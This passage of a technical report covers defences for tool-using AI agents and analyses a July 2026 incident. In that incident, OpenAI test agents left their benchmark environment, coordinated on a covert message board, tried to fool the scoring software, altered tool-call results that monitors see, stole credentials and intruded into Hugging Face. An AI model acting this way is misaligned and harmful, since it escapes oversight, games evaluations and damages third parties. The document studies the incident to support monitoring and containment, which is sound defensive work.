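| Refund $900 | No refund may exceed the price paid | Broker |
| Refund $40 to a new card | Refunds go only to the original card | Broker and payment company |
| Refund the kettle twice | Each item allows one refund | Broker |
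| Export every order | A manager declines | Approval screen |
| Upload the order to an unknown website | The address is not on the list | Firewall |
| Refund $40 for a kettle that arrived intact | Nothing | – |

The last refund passes because the customer, order, amount and card are all correct, although the story is false. The daily limit would allow 50 such refunds. Ma and Schmid found the same kind of gap on AgentDojo, where four of 629 attacks still succeeded against SecureClaw, all using actions that its policy permitted.

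An agent's reply can also do harm. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a simulated refund agent reasoned that it should not reveal internal flags on a customer's profile, then told the customer about internal notes on their past refund behaviour. Checks on tool calls do little to prevent this. Sankar and colleagues found that attacks whose harm lay in the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel tests with their check in place, compared with 41.0% without it. If the agent doesn't need those notes, the shop should keep them out of the agent's input.

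### Progent, CaMeL and later tests

Two systems from 2025 shaped most later research on these limits. One of them, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to write the rules for each task and ordinary software to enforce them. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email says, the initial rules permit only finding that email. If the email asks for a summary on Slack, the model proposes rules that allow reading recent messages and posting to Slack.

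A solver, a program that settles questions of logic, then compares the new rules with the old. The new rules take effect at once if they permit nothing extra, but need approval if they permit any additional call. Even if an attack text leads the model to propose a dangerous rule, the solver will still identify any additional calls the rule permits.

Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, with little loss of usefulness, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. In these tests the software automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, successful attacks on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make.

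*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading untrusted text. One model sees the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an email address. Hostile text can change a value but can't add a step to the program. The software that runs the program labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels before each call.

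CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, but at the shop the request comes from a stranger. The shop would have to supply its own fixed request, such as "process this refund claim", and treat the whole ticket as untrusted text.

CaMeL's strictness has often had significant drawbacks. *Kairos* (2026) compared CaMeL with Progent on AgentDojo, using the same agent model for both. Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on the same benchmark with a different model.

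| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kairos* | None | 28.3% | 87.0% |
| *Kairos* | Progent | 5.4% | 82.1% |
| *Kairos* | CaMeL | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| Ma and Schmid | None | 31.5% | 70.1% |
| Ma and Schmid | SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |

The loss varies with the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's original results, in which OpenAI's o4-mini completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks in AgentDojo's four areas. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about half the tasks in three areas but only 1.4% of the travel tasks. A newer system called TACIT raised that travel figure to 64.3%, though it did worse than CaMeL on Slack tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) attributes the loss to CaMeL's policy checks, which made many tasks impossible and cut its completion rate to 37.5% in the paper's tests. The paper's own system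 achieved roughly double that rate with its checks always on, so tracking where data came from need not reduce task completion so much.

CaMeL checks each call when it happens, so a long task can fail near the end because the plan left out a required approval. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to check the whole plan before anything runs. If the extension finds a path that breaks a rule, it describes the path to the planning model, which tries again. The extension simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

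A refusal that includes a reason can also recover some of the lost work. In *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer wants a refund on a different card from the one they paid with. The check blocks the call and returns the reason, the agent explains the rule, and the customer accepts a refund to the original gift card. Across a broader set of support tasks, Sankar and colleagues found that agents completed 68.9% with a bare refusal, 70.9% when the refusal included the broken rule and a hint, and 72.7% with no check at all. In a sample of 50 attacks, SecureClaw's suggestions of safe next steps raised task completion from 70% to 86% without letting any attack succeed.

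Some measurements of this protection may already be out of date, because newer models resist attacks better. *Least-Privilege Auditing* used recordings of an older agent that followed 45.7% of attacks. The paper also tested a newer agent with no defence, and that agent followed none in 20 runs. But 20 runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in ten, and an attacker can keep sending tickets until one works.

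### Approval by habit

Progent's perfect score with human review depends on the reviewer reading each request, which many people don't do. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, though, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading them.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one approval prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains the decline but not why the rate was low from the start. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own data, because they were working in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would have no consequences for them.

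*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files in real use and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had allowed actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, and suggests that prompts show whether an action can be undone.

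One response is to ask people about fewer, larger decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that request a single approval for a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. They are clearly paying more attention to plans, though many probably reject a plan because they want a different result rather than because they spotted a danger.

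Anthropic's answer is to have another model review each action. This automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic also has a stake in these results because it sells the product and wants agents to run longer without interruption.

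Automated review still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in that experiment. Even after improvements, the reviewer missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to defeat it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also notes that automated permission systems have missed cases in which an agent went further than a deliberately ambiguous request allowed. These error rates are a good reason to keep fixed rules for anything a rule can express, such as whether a refund from the shop may go to a new card.

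Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though it found that testers missed most dangerous commands. A manager who sees two export requests a week, each with the number of customer records involved, may well do better than a tester on the fiftieth prompt of the day, but the experiment did not test this.

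## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on hacking tasks when the models left their test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI offers its customers an automated reviewer that checks an agent's riskier actions, but it was not using the reviewer in these tests.

Hugging Face had a break-in with stolen credentials, while OpenAI had something closer to a control incident, because no outside attacker was directing its agents. Under the two-part guide that NIST is considering, Hugging Face would have used Part A to respond to the same event for which OpenAI would have used mainly Part B.

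The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which agents must turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Hugging Face believed the agents broke in to cheat on the test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' records at OpenAI's request. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

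### The shared credential and the first alert

OpenAI's test machines were not supposed to have unrestricted internet access. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a server that keeps copies of software packages. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential.

In May 2026, agents began using this credential to leave files for one another on the server, which became their first message board. The credential let them write files, so they didn't need a software flaw. On 26 June, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into an administrator's token, and then created two administrator accounts for themselves.

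A separate credential for each run, with permission only to read approved packages, would have prevented agents from leaving those files behind. Responders could also have used it to see which run was misusing the server. The agents might still have gained administrator access, since that depended on a flaw. But their method started with a refresh token, which the shared credential could request, so a credential without that right might have blocked it.

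OpenAI had some warning. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, the day after agents became administrators, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and recognised that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

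OpenAI had both observability and control that day, as Japan's AI Safety Institute uses those terms, but chose not to use its control. One possible reason is that a network scan seemed normal for agents in a hacking test. But the package server was not their assigned target. The agents kept their administrator access for another eight days and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server.

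### The shutdown and the restart

The agents lost that access because they overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders investigated another alert and found an unauthorised account and the add-ons. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flaw and limited the requests agents could make. It brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July.

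These steps were reasonable against the compromise the responders had found. However, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The responders on 27 June had identified the board, but that information apparently had not reached those leaders. OpenAI repaired the server without separating the agents that used it.

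OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached a public website through the rebuilt server at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. That afternoon they started a new message board, this time putting messages in folder names. METR found that agents could do this with the minimum permissions they needed to install packages, so removing the shared credential had not solved the problem. A separate package store for each run would have isolated the agents from each other, and a server with no internet connection would have stopped them from reaching public websites through it.

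Rebuilding the server also could not change what a model had learned. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an internal research model, while agents were using the first message board. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during the run.

Stopping the run on 27 June would have ended the agents' administrator access eight days earlier. Preventing the intrusion would also have required a fuller investigation, because when OpenAI stopped the agents on 5 July, others got out soon after the restart.

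### From user tokens to the private network

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. It confirmed that the accounts had write access and posted the tokens to the message board. The tokens' owners could have made them read-only, which would have blocked this route because the agents needed to upload a dataset. The owners could also have set the tokens to expire, and Hugging Face could have searched its public datasets for exposed tokens and revoked any it found.

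Early on 11 July, one of Hugging Face's production machines processed a dataset that an agent had uploaded and returned part of its own configuration, including production credentials. Less than half an hour later, those credentials were on the message board too. Because the machine opened files from strangers, it should have had as little authority as possible, ideally only a credential for the dataset it was processing. David C recommends this rule for language models that read untrusted text, and it applies equally to ordinary software that does.

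An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test, obtained temporary credentials from a production machine. Their scope was narrow, so the agent could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

Another agent found a much broader credential, a secret for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines that run its services). The agent used it to list about 54 destinations and to inspect one cluster with the equivalent of an administrator's view. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* describes this step as finding "the one credential scoped to everything instead of to one thing." A separate credential for each cluster would have limited the agents to the cluster where they found it, unless they could steal the others too.

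The clusters contained further secrets, including a key to Hugging Face's source code and a key to its private network. Hugging Face had restricted access to the code by network location, much as Okta had done with its Salesforce records. The agents got past this restriction by using the network key to enrol an outside machine in the private network, and they downloaded four private code repositories. If Hugging Face had required staff to approve each new device, the key alone would not have been enough to enrol the machine.

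The agents ran commands on 41 production machines. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to controlling machines in several clusters. Short-lived credentials alone would probably not have stopped them, because they could get new credentials from each machine they entered.

### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system first identified the intrusion. The system uses a language model to separate real problems from everyday noise in security signals, and several signals together pointed to a compromise. METR reports that Hugging Face locked the agents out on Monday 13 July, about two days after its production credentials first leaked. Hugging Face also contacted Modal, a cloud company, about a customer's machine there that the agents had taken over and were using as a base.

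Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The change suggests that the weekend delayed its response, though the company does not say so.

The agents' records show the effect of revocation. One agent told the others on the message board that its token was now invalid. Another, whose token had expired, considered making a new one but decided to wait. But the attack had slowed before Hugging Face acted. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process ended them but does not know which. The lockout removed the remaining agents, which were still copying source code early on 13 July.

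Hugging Face then used its own AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the intruding agents had done. The analysis reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Its later replay of the incident, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, contains 17,613 actions.

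Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models through their providers' standard services. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company.

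Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, argued that restrictions meant to make people safer may be making them less safe. thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, put more of the blame on Hugging Face, which had not applied in advance to the programmes that give approved defenders more access. METR's experience partly supports both views. Its reviewers ran into the same kind of filter while working at OpenAI's offices and could continue only after OpenAI gave them a version without it.

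Special access can therefore solve the problem, but a company may not have time to arrange it during an intrusion. Hugging Face recommends that companies test a capable model in advance and have it ready on their own machines. This suits companies that already run AI models. A small business like the shop, which has no suitable hardware, might do better to apply for special access ahead of time or hire a security firm that has it.

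Hugging Face disabled the affected credentials and issued new ones. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised its users to replace their tokens. It fixed the flaws through which the agents had entered, rebuilt the compromised machines and set stricter rules for what its clusters may run.

Rotating credentials so widely was justified because the agents had stored stolen material in public repositories, where other people could find it. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, reports that a threat-monitoring service automatically catalogued 544 objects from two of these repositories and retrieved 510. A criminal could have done the same, so shutting down OpenAI's agents would not have made the stolen credentials safe.

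### The stolen signing key

OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible for the intrusion. On 13 July, agents broke into OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory server and stole its signing key. They used the key to make an administrator's token, which the server accepted. They also left an encrypted copy of the key on the server, along with the means to decrypt it and code for making tokens, where anyone with access to the server could read them without logging in.

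Six days later, agents from a different internal model found this material during a separate test. They decrypted the key, made a new administrator token and regained control of the server without needing the earlier agents' accounts or tokens. Artifactory accepted the new token because it had a valid signature, and it had no way to check who had made the token.

To prevent this, OpenAI needed to replace the signing key and make the server reject tokens signed with the old one, which would also have forced legitimate users to get new tokens. Revoking the first token would not have been enough, because the agents could make another. Deleting their administrator accounts would not have been enough either. OpenAI had not discovered the theft, so the key remained valid.

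Keeping the key outside the server, in hardware or a separate signing service, would have made it much harder to copy. OpenAI could then have ended the agents' access by shutting them out of the server. With a copy of the key, agents in a later test could start again without help from the agents that had stolen it.

### OpenAI's second alert and containment

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe.

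Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July happened while people were investigating. At 12:03 UTC, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests involving Artifactory's accounts. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret store, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Around 16:00, they took control of the machine running the Artifactory server, then gained administrator access to the cluster. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

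In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of software processes that the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 of the agents' administrator accounts. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running. It initially cut off all outgoing connections from research workloads and blocked their access to Artifactory, and later removed the Artifactory server from the research environment. Blocking access mattered more than deleting the accounts, because the agents could have used a copied signing key to create new administrator tokens as long as they could reach a server that accepted it.

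The same day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and found that they had already been revoked. Hugging Face had rotated two of them during its own response. While investigating, it had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside storage account that OpenAI had linked to its agents.

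OpenAI publicly acknowledged the attack on 21 July. Shutting down every copy of the models took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all workloads using that family of research models were stopped, but on 29 July it found another version still running with little traffic. An inventory of models and the workloads using each one would have sped up the search for remaining copies.

Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion in about two days using evidence from its own systems. OpenAI took about nine days from the same starting point to identify its agents as the cause, even though it had records of their actions and reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from OpenAI's report that the company's monitoring was inadequate. That conclusion is fair for July, but people had already seen the warning signs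 in May and June.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new response plan addresses that failure most directly. The company is writing a list of triggers that require staff to escalate an incident, each with a severity level and a required response. The triggers include attempts to get around a security boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had evidence of at least the unauthorised coordination, so a clear trigger would have made it harder to treat the activity as a normal part of the test.

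OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before acting. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour, and those staff may stop the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is building a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

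If this rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, and the alert had reached staff promptly, they would have paused the agents by about 12:33, two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. Even if notifying staff had taken another 30 minutes, they would have paused the agents well before the secrets were read.

The rule might have made less difference on 27 June. Responders confirmed that the scan was real, but they could have called the alert false because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack systems. OpenAI needs to define a false alarm as activity that stayed inside the test's limits. Otherwise, staff could dismiss any alert that has a familiar explanation, and the 30-minute limit might only speed up wrong decisions.

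In the plan, OpenAI also promises to define who has the authority to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose containment measures, notify affected parties and approve a return to service. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a table that assigns such decisions to roles, but OpenAI's published version lists only the decisions. Approval to return to service is especially important because agents reached the internet so soon after the restart on 7 July.

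To limit what agents can reach, OpenAI is also restricting outgoing connections and requiring stronger isolation for high-risk workloads. It is placing decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them and developing tools to stop every evaluation of a given type at once. The plan recommends least privilege as a general principle but includes little else about credentials. It doesn't commit OpenAI to giving each run its own credential or to changing how it stores signing keys. Both changes would address the routes that agents used on OpenAI's own server.

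Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks and expects the new controls to increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to go further by providing $100 million worth of computing resources for building cyber defences and releasing the details of the hack for others to study.

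### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems." Readers can use OpenAI's timeline to check whether there was anything to detect that early. The table counts back from 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when a Hugging Face production machine first disclosed its configuration.

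| Activity that a monitor could have caught | Time (UTC) | Warning before the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach a public website through Artifactory | 8 July, 00:06 | 77 hours |
| Agents start the new message board | 8 July, 16:01 | 61 hours |
| Agents run commands on the outside machine at Modal | 9 July, 08:30 | 44 hours |
| Agents use leaked credentials at an outside storage service | 9 July, 18:59 | 34 hours |
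| Agents find the 14 Hugging Face user tokens | 10 July, 09:41 | 19 hours |

The timing is therefore plausible. If the monitor had raised a severe alert on any of the first four events, OpenAI would have had more than a day's warning. If it had raised one only on the user tokens, the warning would have been about 19 hours. Counting the breach from 10 July, when agents first used those tokens, would shorten every warning by about 19 hours, but an alert on any of the first three events would still have given more than a day's warning.

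A monitor would also plausibly have recognised what the agents were doing, because they did not hide their reasoning. METR quotes one that called the message board a "covert mailbox among agents", and agents were just as open about wanting to fool the scoring software. OpenAI reports that its automated reviewer, which is a different system, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested.

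But OpenAI did not publish a test of the monitor. Its report does not specify which event would have triggered the page, how severe the alert would have been, or how many false alarms the monitor would have raised over the same period. The number of false alarms matters because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, and too many alerts could have hidden the useful ones. OpenAI also improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the system may do well on this incident but miss the next one.

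METR found that agents had altered the apparent results of some tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records it reviewed. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the manipulation it observed had affected the logs that its monitors see. However, the cases METR found were small experiments, and the steps that agents took to set them up remained visible. A monitor that reads the whole record would probably have detected those steps, but it might miss a more careful attempt.

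METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and found that its analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, describing the AI analysis as "very credulous". These problems suggest that simple fixed alerts, such as one for any outgoing connection from a test machine, should run alongside a model that judges behaviour. They don't show that OpenAI's monitor would have failed, because summarising a long record is harder than flagging an unauthorised connection.

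The claim is also only about the page, and OpenAI had already received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. A page on 8 July would have prevented the intrusion only if the people who received it had stopped the run. The new pause rule makes stopping a run more likely than it was in June, and it improves the chances of preventing an intrusion more than an earlier alert alone would.

### What the outside reviewers could check

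The METR and Redwood review provides strong evidence about what the agents did, but much less about OpenAI's response. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed that the review would not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not test its claims.

The two accounts agree on the outline of the first response, from the outage on 4 July through the investigation and server rebuild to the restart on 7 July. For the earlier part of that period, however, METR depended largely on what OpenAI told it. Its reviewers saw only one agent's record from before the rebuild, and OpenAI told them that the gap in the records left out no critical steps. They had no records from the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Their review therefore can't confirm whether responders on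 27 June had enough information to stop the run, or whether the containment on 20 July was complete.

The terms of the review also affect how far readers can rely on it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, although METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free model use. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR says it stands by its findings, which include much that is embarrassing to OpenAI.

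thezvi (2026) compared the two reports in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* and criticised OpenAI for reflecting too little on its decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. But in its report, OpenAI does not give a reason for the advice on 27 June or explain why news of the message board did not reach the leaders who dealt with the shutdown eight days later.

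## Stopping an agent and withdrawing its access

An engineer can end an agent's process in seconds, but this doesn't withdraw the agent's access, which is recorded in other systems. Withdrawing access takes longer and is easier to get wrong. On 5 July, for example, OpenAI revoked the credentials it knew about, but agents reached the internet again within three days.

### What keeps working after the agent stops

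Suppose the shop's engineer sees a run of strange refunds and ends the support agent's process. Six things could still be working.

| What remains | Why it still works | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A copied token | The receiver checks the token and ignores who sent it | Revocation or expiry |
| A refresh token | It gets new access tokens without the agent | Cancelling it where it came from |
| An open session | The service checked the credential at login and doesn't check again | Closing the session |
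| An account or key the agent created | It has credentials of its own | Finding and deleting it |
| Another agent | It holds its own token for its part of the work | Revoking that token too |
| A scheduled job | The scheduler runs it under a different account | Deleting the job |

Many databases check a password only when a program connects, so a connection opened before a password change stays open. People can miss these sessions because they assume that changing the password ends all access.

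An agent's access can also persist through other agents. When the order system exchanges the support agent's token for one that the delivery company accepts, the new token may remain valid after the first is revoked. RFC 8693, the standard for these exchanges, leaves it to each implementation whether revoking the first token also revokes the second.

After a breach, organisations often repair the visible damage but leave the stolen credentials valid. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* describes an attacker who used secrets stolen from Microsoft's automated build jobs to publish malicious software packages in mid-May 2026. The packages were soon removed, but Microsoft apparently never replaced the secrets. About a month later, the same attacker seems to have used them again to compromise 73 of Microsoft's code repositories.

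An attacker can also add a way in that doesn't depend on a stolen secret. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports on a campaign in November 2026 in which malware collected cloud credentials from more than 1,800 repositories. The malware could then change the cloud settings that control access. In Amazon's cloud, it rewrote a role's trust policy, which lists who may use the role, to accept any account. In Microsoft's, it registered the compromised repository as an approved source of logins. Replacing every token would not have undone either change.

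Narrow permissions make it harder for an intruder to keep access after stolen accounts are recovered. In May, Microsoft (2026) described an intruder who used stolen user accounts to try to add new credentials to a software account. Those credentials would have kept working after the victim recovered the user accounts, but the intruder lacked the permissions to add them. Least privilege had limited the damage and left responders with fewer places to clean up.

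### Why a revoked token can still work

Revoking a token only changes a record on the authorization server. The order system verifies signed tokens without contacting that server, so it keeps accepting a revoked token until the token expires.

With the shop's ten-minute tokens, a token issued at 14:00 and revoked at 14:02 works until 14:10. The tokens Microsoft's identity service issues to software last longer, between 60 and 90 minutes, according to Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Key Vault Integration limitations*. A receiver that checked only the signature could keep accepting one for up to 90 minutes after its owner revoked it.

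The shop could close the gap in several ways. It could check every request centrally, as ASD recommends, which would make revocation immediate. The authorization server could instead send receivers a list of the unique numbers of revoked tokens. This takes fewer resources, but a receiver that misses an update will keep accepting the newly revoked tokens. The order system could also refuse any token that names the support agent, whatever its number. This is often the most practical choice during an incident, because responders may not know which tokens the agent received.

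Replacing the signing key is the most drastic option. In a planned replacement, receivers usually trust both the old and new keys for a while so that nobody loses access. In an emergency, they have to stop trusting the old key at once, including any stored copy of the public key. The shop's other agents and some of its staff then lose access until they get new tokens.

### The order of containment

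The shop should first block new actions. The quickest place to do this is the broker, where staff can change one setting to refuse every call from the agent. They don't need to know the cause before blocking the agent, and they can reverse the block if the alarm is false. The block doesn't affect a thief who sends requests directly to the payment company.

Next, the authorization server should stop issuing tokens to the agent. If staff revoke the existing tokens first, the agent's software will probably request new ones, as it does whenever a token fails. An intruder on the same machine can also request them.

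Staff then revoke anything that can produce further access, such as refresh tokens, API keys and the registration that lets the agent's machine prove its identity. If they delete only the machine's current certificate, the identity software will automatically replace it. They also close open sessions.

If someone may have copied the signing key, the shop has to replace it. Replacing the key interrupts everyone, so it usually comes after the less disruptive steps. But if there is good evidence that a thief has the key, replacing it should come first, because the other steps don't stop the thief from making new tokens.

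After withdrawing the agent's access, staff can search for accounts, keys, roles, trust settings and scheduled jobs that it created. The search is slow, and if they searched first, an attacker who still had access could add a new account while they were deleting the last one.

The last step is to test that each service refuses the old credentials. The test has to bypass the broker, because the broker's block would make a working token appear revoked. An engineer can use a saved copy of each token to send a harmless request directly to the service from another machine, such as a lookup of a nonexistent order.

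### The support agent, minute by minute

In this invented example, a thief has found the support agent's payment token in a log file and is issuing one $100 refund a minute. So far, the shop's staff have seen only an alert about refunds at exactly the limit.

| Time | What the staff do | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Receive the alert, after 12 refunds in 12 minutes | Everything the agent's credentials permit |
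| 14:02 | Block all the agent's calls at the broker and send new tickets to people | Use copied tokens directly |
| 14:03 | Disable the agent's identity at the authorization server | Use tokens issued before 14:03 |
| 14:04 | Compare records and find that the 12 refunds are missing from the shop's own log | The same |
| 14:05 | Revoke the payment token, cancel refresh tokens, remove the machine's registration and close sessions | Read orders with any order token that is still valid |
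| 14:08 | Confirm with the cloud provider that nobody has copied the signing key | The same |
| 14:13 | Wait for the last order token to expire | Use anything the agent set up earlier |
| 14:15 | Begin searching, and find three refunds that the agent had scheduled for 18:00 | The same, until staff cancel them |
| 14:50 | Test the old tokens from an outside machine, and see every service refuse them | Nothing that the staff have found |

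If a hostile ticket had steered the agent, the block at 14:02 would have stopped it after about two more refunds. The thief didn't use the broker, and so got about five more refunds, for a total of $1,700. If nobody had answered the alert, the payment company's daily limit would have stopped the refunds at $2,000. The staff's work saved $300 that day, plus up to $2,000 for each further day the thief would have kept the token.

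The thief's refunds stopped at 14:05, but the access lasted until some time after 14:15. The three scheduled refunds would have gone out at 18:00 under the payment queue's account, even with the agent switched off and all its tokens invalid. They may have been legitimate refunds for returned goods, so someone has to check each one before cancelling it.

For the step at 14:05, finance has to know in advance which token belongs to the support agent and what else uses it. If the accountant's monthly reports use the same token, revoking it breaks the reports, and someone worried about that may hesitate.

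### When the shutdown does the damage

Robert Saul's team at AWS helps customers respond to incidents in Amazon's cloud. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, the slides for a talk at NIST's May 2026 workshop, Saul argues that customers improvise containment during an incident, and that the action they choose "causes more damage than the attacker" because nobody has worked out which parts of the business depend on which component.

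Saul writes that killing an agent can corrupt other systems' data, that returning to an earlier model version can break services that rely on the current one, and that isolating a vector store (the database in which an AI system looks up relevant documents) can take down the live service.

The first of these could easily happen at the shop. Suppose the agent sends a $40 refund and the engineer kills the agent before it marks the order as refunded. The payment company has moved the money, but the order doesn't show the refund. When the customer writes again, a staff member who checks only the order refunds it a second time. Blocking new calls while letting a call already in progress finish and record its result would avoid this, but the agent would stay active for a few more seconds. That is acceptable for refunds of $100, but it would be a terrible choice if the call in progress were an export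 of the whole customer list.

Saul's slides warn that a shutdown can do more harm than an attack, but they include no cases or counts to show how often this happens. A team that dreads an outage could also misuse the warning to justify leaving an agent running. Saul partly guards against this by asking teams to work out the consequences of doing nothing as well.

The remedy is to make the decisions beforehand. For each component, Saul recommends a decision tree that covers what the component does for the business, the ways to contain it, the business cost of each, and who has the authority to accept that cost. Responders, machine-learning engineers and business owners should check the tree together. Saul also recommends an up-to-date inventory of non-human identities, each with a human owner and a tested revocation procedure. The shop had no such inventory, so its response stalled at 14:05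 in the timeline.

### A decision tree for the support agent

In this invented example, the agent handles 100 tickets an hour, 20 of which ask for refunds. A person needs five minutes for each ticket and costs the shop $25 an hour. If people take over only the refund requests, each hour's tickets take them 100 minutes and cost the shop about $42. If they take over every ticket, that rises to 500 minutes and about $208.

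| Question | If yes | If no | Business cost of acting | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
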